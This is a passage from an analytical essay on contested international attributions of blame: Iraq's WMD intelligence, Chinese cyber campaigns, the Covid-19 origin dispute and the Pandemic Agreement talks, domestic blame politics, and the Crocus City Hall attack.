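On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented intelligence on Iraq's alleged weapons programmes to the United Nations Security Council. He described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States invaded the following month, and nobody ever found the laboratories. In 2005 a presidential commission told George W. Bush that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reported in *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*.

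The claims about biological weapons depended heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, a CIA officer told the commission that he had telephoned the agency's director, George Tenet, at about midnight before Powell spoke to warn him against relying on Curveball, and that Tenet had replied that he was exhausted. Tenet told the commission that he did not recall any such warning. Security Council members could not have known about any of this, but they did have another source in the UN inspectors working in Iraq, who were not finding weapons where American agencies had said they would. The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a 'Curveball'*, an opinion piece, argues that the commission's findings vindicated the inspectors.

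Sceptics have cited Iraq to question American accusations ever since, including those over the 2013 chemical attack on Ghouta. The comparison is only partly fair. In the Iraq case, analysts inferred hidden programmes from a few poor sources, whereas in the Sony case the FBI had the malware and thousands of damaged computers. But someone who cannot see the secret evidence for a new accusation cannot tell which of the two cases it more closely resembles.

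### What distrust does to an accusation

A simple calculation with illustrative, not measured, numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that an audience initially thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the suspect is guilty. Everyone agrees that the accuser would make the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true, but they disagree about how likely the accuser would be to make it if it were false, whether by lying or by honest mistake.

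A trusting audience puts the chance of a false claim at 0.1. By Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a claim using new evidence, its belief in the accusation rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.90. (The starting probabilities cancel out because they are equal.) A distrustful audience, perhaps thinking of Iraq, puts the chance of a false claim at 0.7, so its belief rises only from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 0.56.

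If the accuser now publishes evidence that the audience can check, and that is five times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, the distrustful audience's odds that the claim is true rise from 0.9:0.7 to 4.5:0.7, a probability of about 0.87.

| Audience | At the start | After the accusation | After checkable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Distrustful | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

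The evidence raises the distrustful audience's belief by about 0.30 and the trusting audience's by less than 0.08. A government that tests its case on a trusting audience will therefore underestimate how much it needs to publish.

The calculation favors the accuser in two ways. The five-to-one ratio assumes that the audience thinks the evidence would be hard to fake. After the forged header in Olympic Destroyer, some listeners might consider the evidence only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and they would reach only 0.72. The starting point may also be too high for some audiences. An ally of the suspect might begin at 0.2 and reach only about 0.56, even with the full five-to-one evidence. Rivalry and alliance affect both how guilty a suspect seems beforehand and how far an audience trusts the accuser, so some disagreement would remain even with good evidence.

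*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (Jardine, Porter and Shandler, 2024) used an experiment with 2,025 Americans to test the idea that the public must reach a threshold of certainty before it supports an economic, diplomatic or military response to a cyberattack. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Shandler says that even a minor attack can cause enough fear to change people's world views. Frightened people may accept a weak case, which fits Schulzke's account of the first days after an attack. Because the experiment's participants were American, however, it is little help in predicting what would persuade a neutral government.

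### What allies add

Governments often respond to doubts about their evidence by making accusations jointly, as they did over NotPetya. A joint statement is harder to dismiss as a quarrel between two rivals, and it spreads the risk of retaliation. It also adds evidence if the other signatories have checked the case against their own intelligence.

How much additional accusers add depends almost entirely on whether they reached their conclusions independently. Suppose six governments accuse the same suspect, and a distrustful audience rates each of them as it rated the first. If all six reached their conclusions independently, the audience's belief in the accusation rises from 0.56 to 0.82, slightly less than one piece of checkable evidence would achieve. If five of them relied on the sixth's intelligence, its belief stays at 0.56. An accusation from one government that the audience trusts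 would raise its belief more than all six.

Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these situations they are looking at. Allies share intelligence, and Egloff and Smeets list allies' positions among the factors a government weighs before accusing anyone. The signatures on a joint accusation may therefore be a better guide to alliances than to who examined the evidence.

China exploits this ambiguity. In August 2025 Spain's National Intelligence Centre joined American and other agencies in a public advisory on Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign they attributed to China. The agencies named three entities and said the hackers had been active since at least 2021. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of forming "small groupings" to smear others and said the allies had themselves been victims of American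 eavesdropping. Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, quoted an expert who saw the growing number of accusers as a coalition to contain China. Each new signature can therefore serve as corroboration for Washington and as evidence of containment for Beijing.

The Chinese reading is self-serving, but some signatures on a joint accusation carry more information than others. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026) reported that in July 2026 China rejected a claim by the United States and Paraguay that they had found a China-linked intrusion into Paraguayan government systems. Paraguay owned those systems and could inspect them itself, which is a better reason to believe it than solidarity would be.

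Eichensehr's *The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* proposes a more general answer, arguing that international law should require accusers to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the claim. Distrustful governments could then test an accusation before deciding how far to trust a signature. But a government with only secret evidence would have to stay silent or break the rule, so some true accusations would go unmade.

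### When the accused accuses

An accused government can also attack the accuser's credibility, as China did over Volt Typhoon. Nayak and colleagues say hackers in that case had access to critical American infrastructure for at least five years. The Chinese Foreign Ministry, citing a Chinese cybersecurity institution, called Volt Typhoon an international ransomware group and claimed that American intelligence agencies and security companies had framed China to win larger budgets from Congress.

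Egloff and Smeets also list budgets among the reasons for going public, so the suggested motive isn't absurd. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that anyone invented the intrusion. The ransomware theory also fits the reported behaviour badly, because ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, and an intruder who stays hidden for years collects no ransom.

China has also begun to make detailed accusations of its own. Hurel, in *The Challenge of Non-Western Cyber Attribution*, counts Iran, Venezuela and Ethiopia among the other countries that now do so, after more than a decade in which Western governments led the practice. Three Chinese accusations came in 2025:

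- In April China named three alleged NSA agents and implicated two American universities. According to Fidelity's *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*, the accusers did not specify what the universities had done.
- In August the Cyber Security Association of China described two American operations that had reached China through countries including Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands, as the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025) records.
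- In October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of using 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre that generates China's standard time. The ministry said that it had evidence but did not include it in its post, Fortune (2025) noted.

The October accusation could be true, but it has the same weakness that Schneier found in the FBI's case against North Korea. The Times report that helped settle the argument over Sony also revealed that the NSA had broken into Chinese networks, so an American disclosure gave Beijing published grounds for its own complaint. This can work even if neutral governments don't believe China's version of Volt Typhoon, because if they come to distrust both sides equally, neither side's accusations will influence them much.

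Governments that deny an accusation in public may also be franker in private. American media reported that Chinese officials indicated at a cybersecurity meeting in December 2024 that China was behind attacks on American infrastructure, and that the attacks were a result of American military support for Taiwan. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025), a spokesperson called this "complete disinformation". If the report is accurate, the two governments already agreed in private about who was responsible, and their dispute was more about Taiwan than about the evidence. Even if it is false, they were still discussing cybersecurity while accusing each other in public.

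## Covid-19: when the suspected state holds the evidence

Nobody doubted that someone was behind the attacks on Sony and the Winter Olympics, but whether anyone is to blame for Covid-19 is itself disputed. The virus that causes it, SARS-CoV-2, may have passed from an animal to a person, or it may have escaped from a laboratory through a researcher's mistake. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic killed at least 20 million people.

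Covid-19 also differs from a cyberattack in who controls the evidence. A cyberattack leaves traces on the victim's own machines. The first known Covid-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan in December 2019, so the Chinese government controls the hospital files, market records and laboratories, while most of the people who want answers live elsewhere.

### Market or laboratory

The case for an animal origin centres on Wuhan's Huanan seafood market, where traders also sold live wild animals. The fullest review of the evidence is WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). Investigators identified 174 people who fell ill in December 2019. About a third of those with a known exposure history had a link to the market, and even patients with no known link tended to live near it. These figures may exaggerate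 the market's role, because doctors were at first more likely to count patients who had been there.

In early 2020 Chinese investigators took 923 swabs from stalls, cages, drains and other surfaces at the market, and 73 contained the virus. Some of the positive swabs came from stalls that also held DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. The DNA shows that the animals had been there but not that they were infected, since a sick trader or customer could have left virus on the same surface. All 457 animals the investigators tested were negative, but the species they listed did not include raccoon dogs, and SAGO thinks many animals had probably gone by then. By contrast, when officials culled civets and raccoon dogs at a market in Guangdong after a new outbreak of the related disease SARS at the end of 2003, they also tested the animals and found the virus in 14 of 18.

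Genetic evidence also gives some support to an animal origin. Two lineages of the virus were circulating at the start, and the market swabs contained both. Some researchers infer that the virus jumped to people at least twice, which a supply of infected animals would explain more easily than one laboratory accident. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page that blames a laboratory, asserts that all cases stem from a single introduction into humans. The lineages differ by only two letters in a genome of about 30,000, so a single jump followed by mutation remains possible.

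The laboratory hypothesis starts from the location of the outbreak. Wuhan is home to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, but the closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2 come from bats in Laos and the Chinese province of Yunnan, more than 1,000 km away. The institute had stored a sample of the Yunnan virus for years. The market's suppliers included farms in Yunnan, so animals could also have made that journey. The stored virus is also too different from SARS-CoV-2 to be its source. It matches 96.1% of the SARS-CoV-2 genome and the closest Laotian virus matches 96.8%, whereas American intelligence analysts expect a direct ancestor to match more than 99%.

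Proponents of the laboratory hypothesis also cite the furin cleavage site, a feature of the virus's spike protein that helps it infect human cells. None of the virus's close relatives has one. In 2018 the institute's American partner, EcoHealth Alliance, sought funding for a project that included inserting such sites into bat coronaviruses, but the funder rejected the proposal. SAGO notes that similar sites occur naturally in more distantly related coronaviruses. It found no scientific evidence of deliberate manipulation, though it accepts that biology alone cannot rule it out. Even without manipulation, a researcher could have caught the virus while collecting or handling samples.

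The published evidence favours an animal origin, but it is lopsided because scientists could analyse the market swabs, while nobody outside China has been able to examine the laboratories' records. China's disease control centre released genetic data from the swabs only in 2023, three years after collecting them, and WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* urged scientists to publish whatever else they had.

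### What the missing records could show

When SAGO's report came out, WHO (2025) listed three kinds of information that it had requested from China and not received.

| Missing information | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of virus sequences from early patients | How varied the virus already was, and so roughly when and how often it entered people |
| Details of the animals in Wuhan's markets and of the farms that supplied them | Infections in animals or farm workers before December 2019, which would come close to proving a natural origin |
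| Research, safety and staff health records from Wuhan's laboratories | An early infection among staff, or a very close relative of the virus in storage, which would point strongly to an accident |

Incriminating laboratory records could almost settle the matter, but clean ones could not, because sceptics would ask whether somebody had edited them. An innocent government would therefore gain less from opening its files than one might expect. Some evidence is probably lost for good. Bannan (2026), in *Assessing the Origin of the COVID19 Pandemic Is Still Important*, says that the Wuhan police suppressed exchanges between doctors early in the outbreak, which interfered with contact tracing.

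China has withheld information about the market as well as its laboratories, even though the market information might have cleared the laboratories. Its secrecy therefore does not necessarily mean that the virus came from a laboratory. Chinese law prohibits the wildlife trade in such markets, so officials had something to hide whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory. American intelligence agencies judged in 2021 that Chinese officials had not known of the virus before the outbreak, and that they obstructed investigation partly because they were unsure where it might lead.

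### Investigating with the suspect's consent

At the World Health Assembly in May 2020, member states asked the WHO to help identify the source of the virus. The WHO cannot enter a country without permission, so it negotiated the terms of the inquiry with China. International experts spent about four weeks there in January and February 2021, working with Chinese counterparts and relying heavily on analyses by Chinese institutions. A Chinese review of 76,253 medical files had found no earlier outbreak, but its criteria were so strict that it would have missed milder cases. Staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology told the visitors that they had followed proper procedures, and nobody inspected the laboratories.

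The joint WHO-China report of March 2021 called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The team did not have the evidence to justify that phrase, and the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, immediately said that the possibility needed further investigation. In July China rejected his plan for a second phase of the study, which included audits of Wuhan's laboratories.

The WHO then set up SAGO, with 27 scientists serving in a personal capacity. It met 52 times before publishing its report on 27 June 2025. SAGO concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had come from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, but it could not say when, where or how. It could not assess whether a laboratory accident was the cause, so it neither confirmed nor ruled out that possibility.

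The panel was not unanimous. Its Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked the WHO not to list them as authors, and another member, Carlos Morel, resigned two weeks before publication. A Cuban member stayed on but objected to considering a laboratory accident at all. The report gives no reasons for the withdrawals, though three of these five scientists, besides the Chinese member, work in countries with close ties to China. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins* reports that 23 of the panel's 27 original members restated its conclusions in *Nature*. SAGO's first term has since ended, and the WHO has called for new members.

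In a white paper in April 2025, the Chinese government said that the work in China to trace the virus's origin was complete and that the virus had arrived on frozen goods from abroad. SAGO, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of pathogens, found no evidence for the frozen-goods theory. When the WHO asked for laboratory audits in Wuhan, China proposed similar investigations of laboratories in other countries.

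Governments outside China have withheld information too. The WHO asked for the data behind American and German assessments of the virus's origin, but Tedros said in June 2025 that neither the WHO nor SAGO had seen the intelligence reports or their underlying data, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. SAGO, the only panel with an international mandate to weigh the evidence, therefore had to work without the files held by China or these governments.

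### Divided American agencies

American intelligence agencies have seen more than SAGO, but they disagree as well. The National Intelligence Council (NIC) coordinates their joint assessments, which changed as follows:

| Date | Animal origin more likely | Laboratory or research accident more likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Four agencies and the NIC (low confidence) | FBI (moderate) | Three agencies |
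| 2023 | Four agencies and the NIC | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy (low) | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the NIC | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy (low), CIA (low) | Apparently one |

US intelligence agencies all agree that the virus was not a biological weapon. By 2023 they had found no direct evidence that a safety incident had occurred at a Wuhan laboratory, or that any laboratory there had held the virus before the pandemic.

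The CIA's change of position in January 2025 attracted the most attention, but a source told NBC that it came from a review of existing information, not new intelligence (ASCP, *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked*, 2025). According to The Washington Times (2025), President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had ordered the review in the administration's last days, and the outgoing CIA director told analysts to be more decisive. The next director, John Ratcliffe, had long argued that the virus leaked from a laboratory and promised to get the agency "off the sidelines". Axios (2025) reported his view that the question had consequences for relations with China.

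The timing suggests that Ratcliffe did not dictate the result. A memo dated 17 January 2025, three days before the change of president, already recorded the CIA's new position. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained the memo through a lawsuit in June 2026. The group's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* adds that officials still considered both explanations plausible and planned a new panel of outside experts. Nobody has said publicly whether that panel met.

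The number of agencies on each side is weak evidence of which side is right. Analysts whose director wants a decision may choose a side, with low confidence, without learning anything new. The agencies also share sources, so their judgements are not independent, and the same is true of governments that sign a joint accusation. According to a 2023 memo quoted in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, Hart's partisan case for the laboratory theory, the Department of Energy has no authority to collect intelligence on the question and relies on other agencies. In the same memo, the NIC listed the main gaps in its knowledge and wrote "No specific action planned" beside the first two.

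The memos also show how little has become public since Congress ordered declassification in 2023. A covering letter from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) names seven agencies and departments that withheld passages. According to the January 2025 memo, two agencies changed their confidence in some judgements because of "new reporting", but the agencies' names and what they had learned are redacted in the released version. Officials also blacked out the statement that the CIA had low confidence, although the agency itself had announced this 17 months earlier. They restored the statement in a second release in November 2026.

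The same office was much less cautious in another release that June, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Its title presents a laboratory origin as fact, although no agency is known to hold that view with more than moderate confidence. In the release, ODNI's director, Tulsi Gabbard, accused Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's best-known infectious disease official, of manipulating the agencies' assessments. Accusations like this one are aimed partly at domestic rivals.

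Critics of the agencies have a reasonable complaint about one document. In May 2020, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a national laboratory, found that conditions at the Wuhan institute were ripe for an accidental release. CIA officer James Erdman told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the agencies had left what seems to be this report out of their public assessments, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*. Such conditions do not show that an accident happened, but people who learn of such an omission years later have less reason to trust what the agencies publish next.

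### Australia's call and America's exit

In April 2020, when almost nothing was known about the origin of Covid-19, Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international inquiry. A week later the Chinese ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and imposed duties of 80.5% on Australian barley. Over the next months it also restricted Australian wine, coal, lobsters and timber.

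China gave technical reasons for restricting Australian imports, such as dumping and faulty labels, and its barley investigation had begun in 2018. But few observers thought the timing was a coincidence. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances. They included Australia's call for an inquiry, its 2018 exclusion of the telecoms company Huawei from its 5G network, and its 2018 laws against foreign interference. The call for an inquiry worsened a relationship that was already bad.

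On 19 May 2020, the day its duties on Australian barley took effect, China joined the World Health Assembly's consensus on a resolution to find the source of the virus. The resolution left the terms of any mission to China open to negotiation, which an independent inquiry of the kind Payne wanted might not have done. China could therefore accept an investigation while punishing Australia.

Trade between Australia and China recovered although the two governments had not agreed on the origin of the virus and no new evidence had brought them closer. After Australia elected a new government in 2022, ministers resumed talks, and China lifted its duties on barley in August 2023 and on wine in March 2024. One would expect this if the dispute was mostly a result of wider tension, but the trade measures may still have discouraged other governments from asking about the origin.

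The United States quarrelled with the WHO as well as China. In April 2020 President Trump suspended payments to the agency, accusing it of covering up for China, and in July he gave notice of withdrawal. Joe Biden cancelled the notice on his first day in office, and Trump reissued it on his first day back, in January 2025. His order cited the agency's handling of the pandemic, its alleged lack of independence and the size of American contributions. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the Canadian outlet Rebel News (*WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, 2026).

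Disputed blame was therefore one of several motives. By withdrawing, Washington lost its vote and voice in the organisation that is still asking China for the data. The withdrawal also removed China's most prominent accuser from the talks on a pandemic treaty.

### An agreement without an answer

On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. In committee the day before, 124 countries, including China, voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. SAGO published its inconclusive report five weeks later.

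This is strong evidence that governments can agree on rules without first agreeing about what happened. They decided to negotiate in December 2021, five months after China refused the laboratory audits. American and Chinese diplomats then took part in the same talks for three years while the FBI suspected a Chinese laboratory. The agreement asks governments to reduce the risks of both animal infection and laboratory accidents, and they could see the sense in doing both without knowing which had caused Covid-19.

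Yet the agreement does not resolve the central issue in the origin dispute, access for investigators. In May 2021 an independent panel that the WHO had convened at its members' request recommended that the agency be able to send investigators to any country at short notice, with access to relevant sites. The agreement does not give the WHO this power, so it would still have to negotiate access in a new outbreak.

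China had an obvious reason to resist such a power, and the dispute probably made a compromise harder. But many governments are unwilling to admit foreign inspectors even when no one has accused them of anything. The United States, the loudest critic of China's secrecy, itself rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, saying they threatened its sovereignty. The gap in the agreement would probably have existed even if everyone had accepted an animal origin.

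The agreement also left unfinished its annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, which would set out how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and what they receive in return. Governments cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, according to Infobae's *La OMS destaca "avances" en las negociaciones para el sistema de acceso* (2026). Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. They met again in September and November without agreeing on a final text, and now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Further rounds are due in January, February and March.

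Countries negotiating the pandemic treaty are divided over how to share viruses and the products developed from them, not over the origin of Covid-19. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes a dispute mainly between richer and poorer countries, although its headline is premature in calling the treaty signed. Richer countries want laboratories to upload sequences quickly to databases that scientists can easily use, as Chinese scientists did in January 2020, which helped companies develop vaccines fast. Poorer countries want a guarantee that if they share a virus, they will get the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Some would limit database access to registered users who had signed contracts with the WHO.

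Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO access to a target of 20% of their relevant production in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it donated and the rest at affordable prices. The annex has to define who counts as a participating manufacturer. According to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*, African governments have also proposed keeping samples and data under national or regional control, so that a company would need one contract for access and another with the WHO for sharing the benefits. In September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens, laboratories and databases the system should cover. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that the mood was mostly calm and that some delegations saw no reason to hurry.

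Poorer countries are mistrustful because rich countries bought enough vaccine for their populations several times over while poorer ones waited. Hardly anyone disputes these facts or who was responsible, but this has not made the annex any easier to conclude. If governments adopt it, they will have a system for sharing sequences like those the WHO is still requesting from early 2020, but no right to see a laboratory's records.

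## Why governments blame foreign rivals at home

In the spring of 2020 nobody knew where Covid-19 came from, but politicians in Washington and Beijing were telling their own citizens that the other country was at fault. Politicians aim such accusations at people at home as much as at the accused. An accusation can be useful to a government whether or not it is true, and it may be hard to take back once the government has come to rely on it.

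### What a foreign culprit is good for

A government that has handled a disaster badly can deflect criticism by blaming whoever caused it. Blaming foreigners for disease is an old habit. Porumbescu, Moynihan and colleagues (2022) recall in *When blame avoidance backfires* that different factions called the flu pandemic of 1918 the French, Russian, Chinese or Spanish flu. An accusation against a foreign government can be true. China did withhold information about Covid-19, and American officials who had also acted too late could say so. But those officials then depend on the accusation for their own defence. If they concede that the facts are uncertain, people will ask again what they did. They also have reason to avoid a joint inquiry, because it might examine their own government too.

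An outside enemy can also increase a leader's support. The political scientist John Mueller called this the "rally round the flag" effect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Gallup's measure of approval for George W. Bush rose from 51% to 90% in about two weeks. The effect usually fades, so a leader who has benefited from it has reason to keep public attention on the enemy. The opposition may take a hard line too. In May 2020, according to Morning Consult's *As Trump and Biden Spar Over China, Neither Has a Clear Edge*, Donald Trump's campaign was calling Joe Biden "China's puppet", while Biden's said that Trump had "rolled over" for Beijing. When both parties compete to sound tough, neither can easily defend a compromise.

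Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public commitment. James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 while writing about military threats. Michael Tomz tested it in 2007 by asking Americans to judge a president's response to one country's invasion of another. Disapproval was 16 points higher when the president had threatened to intervene and then did nothing than when he had stayed out from the start. An accusation starts to work like a threat once the leader promises to punish the culprit. If he signs a treaty instead, he has to explain why.

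Audience costs don't always prevent agreement. Fearon argued that they make threats more believable, which can help rivals settle without fighting. By the same reasoning, an accusation deserves more belief if being wrong would badly damage the accuser. Leaders can also reduce audience costs. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that Americans punished a president less for backing down if he said that new information had changed his mind. If this holds for accusations, better evidence could help even if it convinces nobody in the accused country, because it would give the accuser a respectable reason to drop the accusation.

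### A tweet and a memo

On 12 March 2020 Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, suggested on Twitter that the US Army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan. Stanford FSI's *Virality Project (China)* explains that the theory drew on American military personnel attending the Military World Games, a sports event held in Wuhan in October 2019. Zhao posted a clip in which the head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that some people who died of Covid-19 might not have been tested, but the clip contained no evidence that soldiers had carried the virus to China.

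Most people in China cannot open Twitter, but Zhao's claim still reached them. By noon the next day, users of the Chinese network Weibo had read a topic about his tweets more than 4.7 million times, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese foreign ministry spokesman tweets claim US military brought coronavirus to Wuhan*. State media had been criticising American officials for repeating debunked conspiracy theories, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Chinese State Media* found that they took up Zhao's line after 12 March. However, *COVID-19 and the International Politics of Blame* (2023) notes that Chinese leaders also acknowledged failings in public health governance to their own citizens and accepted the need for reform.

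Within a week Trump was regularly saying "Chinese virus". He told reporters that he had chosen the phrase because China was falsely claiming that American soldiers had spread the disease. Zhao's tweet had given him a justification, though he may have had other motives.

A month later the American accusation became a campaign strategy. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which helps Republicans win Senate seats, sent candidates a 57-page memo dated 17 April, written by the firm of the Republican strategist Brett O'Donnell. In a passage quoted by Fox News, the memo advised candidates not to defend Trump, except over his restrictions on travel from China, if they were asked whether he was to blame for the spread of the virus. They should "attack China" instead. Isenstadt (2020), in *'Don't defend Trump – attack China'*, reported that the memo described the pandemic as a "Chinese hit-and-run"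 and told candidates to promise sanctions.

*Sullivan picks up on GOP campaign memo to attack China*, by the Alaskan journalist Dermot Cole, quotes a line from the memo that explicitly deflects blame, claiming that American health officials acted late because China had lied about the extent of the virus. China's secrecy may well have slowed the response, but it cannot explain delays after the danger was clear. The memo also advised candidates accused of racism to reply that they blamed the Chinese Communist Party, not Chinese Americans.

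The Senate GOP memo protected senators more than the president. It advised candidates pressed on the subject to say they wished everyone had acted earlier, including elected officials, the CDC and the World Health Organization. The Week's *Trump campaign slams Senate GOP for memo advising candidates 'don't defend Trump'* reported that Trump's campaign was furious and had warned that candidates who failed to defend him would face consequences.

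### Did blaming China move voters?

Porumbescu and colleagues tested the phrase "Chinese virus" on Americans in late June 2020. They recruited 1,945 people online and kept 1,439 usable responses. Each participant read a short text about the Trump administration's efforts to test people for the virus. Four groups read versions that used either "Chinese virus" or "COVID-19" and gave either the share of people who could get a test or the share who could not. A fifth group read a text that neither named the virus nor gave any figures.

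The phrase did not significantly increase blame for the Chinese government (F = 0.305, p = 0.58), according to an earlier version of the paper, *Motivated Reasoning and Blame* (Porumbescu, Moynihan and colleagues, 2020). It did make people more likely to pick Chinese residents when asked which ethnic group was most responsible for spreading the virus in the United States (F = 6.39, p = 0.012). That effect was small. With 1,150 degrees of freedom, the wording explains 6.39 / (6.39 + 1,150), or roughly half of one per cent, of the variation in answers.

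Participants also answered an open question about who in the United States had done a bad job, and why. Those who had read "Chinese virus" were more likely to write about Trump, and conservatives drove the effect. This may be a backfire, as the researchers call it, but asking about the United States steers people away from naming China, and the phrase was so closely tied to Trump that it may simply have reminded them of him. The sample was not representative, and everyone in it had been hearing the phrase for months. Even in the group that read neither phrase, conservatives on average rated the Chinese government's responsibility at 7.8 out of 10 and everyone else at 5.8, which left limited room for one more mention to have an effect.

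The best evidence on votes comes from Neundorf and Pardos-Prado (2021), in *The Impact of Covid-19 on Trump's Electoral Demise*. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 people in the United States between 21 and 29 October 2020, shortly before the presidential election. A quarter read nothing about Covid-19. The others read either about the collapse of the economy, about the death toll and criticism of the government, or about how the virus had spread along travel routes from central China and how many immigrants lived in the United States.

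Only the economic text changed Trump's support on average, cutting the share who intended to vote for him by 7 to 9 percentage points. The text about the government's record hurt him badly among people aged 55 to 70. The text about China and immigration did not help him overall, but it did not accuse Beijing, so it is only an indirect test of the memo's advice. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a shift of about ten points in how warmly people felt towards Trump, so they could easily have missed an effect of two or three points, and even smaller effects can decide elections.

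There is some evidence that a crisis can briefly raise support for a leader. The psychologist Joshua Hart (2021), in *Did the COVID-19 pandemic help or hurt Donald Trump's political fortunes?*, surveyed 1,763 adults in six waves between 23 March and 1 June 2020. He reminded some of them of the pandemic before asking about Trump, and others only afterwards. At first, the reminder raised support for Trump among Republicans worried about the disease. By the time the economy began to reopen, it lowered their support.

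Polls similarly show that voters blamed China without much rewarding Trump for blaming it. In mid-May 2020 voters held China mostly responsible for the spread of the virus in the United States, but 40% trusted Biden to manage relations with China and 38% trusted Trump, a difference within the margin of error. Morning Consult's *More Voters Blame Trump for COVID-19 Spread* found that between mid-April and late May voters became less likely to blame China and more likely to blame Trump. Trump continued to blame China during the autumn campaign. The China Project's *Trump revives effort to shift blame for COVID-19 failures* quotes him saying that the pandemic "was China's fault" and that China would pay a big price.

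It is much less clear whether Zhao's tweet helped the Chinese government. A review by Yongshun Cai finds little research on how well such strategies work in China. The American results suggest that politicians would lose few votes by dropping a foreign accusation, but they may still refuse because they act on what they believe voters want.

### Crocus City Hall

On 22 March 2024, gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside Moscow. The Islamic State claimed the attack that day and soon published a video that the gunmen had filmed. American officials blamed its Afghan branch, known as IS-K, and said Ukraine was not involved.

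On 7 March the US embassy in Moscow publicly warned that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts, and advised Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. American officials said they had also warned the Russian authorities. On the same day Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, announced that it had stopped an IS-K attack on a Moscow synagogue, so it knew the group was a danger. Yet on 19 March, three days before the massacre, President Vladimir Putin told FSB officers that Western warnings of attacks resembled blackmail and were meant to frighten Russian society.

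Putin spoke to the nation the day after the attack. He did not mention the Islamic State, but said the gunmen had been heading for Ukraine, where somebody had prepared a "window" for them to cross the border. Two days later he accepted that radical Islamists had carried out the killings and asked who had ordered them. The FSB's director, Alexander Bortnikov, then said, without publishing evidence, that Western and Ukrainian intelligence services had helped, naming the United States and Britain.

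Deflection explains this well, since both men had a security failure to account for. Blaming Ukraine also helped the war effort, which already needed public support. But Russian officials may have partly believed the accusation, because the police caught the suspects in a region bordering Ukraine, and Ukraine's security services had killed people inside Russia before. Polls over the following weeks found that about half of Russians blamed Ukraine, roughly as one would expect in a country where the state controls television.

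The war was a far greater obstacle to agreement between Russia and Ukraine than their dispute over who was behind the Crocus attack. Russia's accusation against Ukraine is very unlikely to have prevented a peace agreement in 2024, because the two countries had not held serious peace talks since the spring of 2022. Russian investigators still said in 2025 that the gunmen had acted in the interests of Ukraine's leadership, but the two governments met in Istanbul that year and agreed to exchange prisoners.

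### How long a false belief lasts

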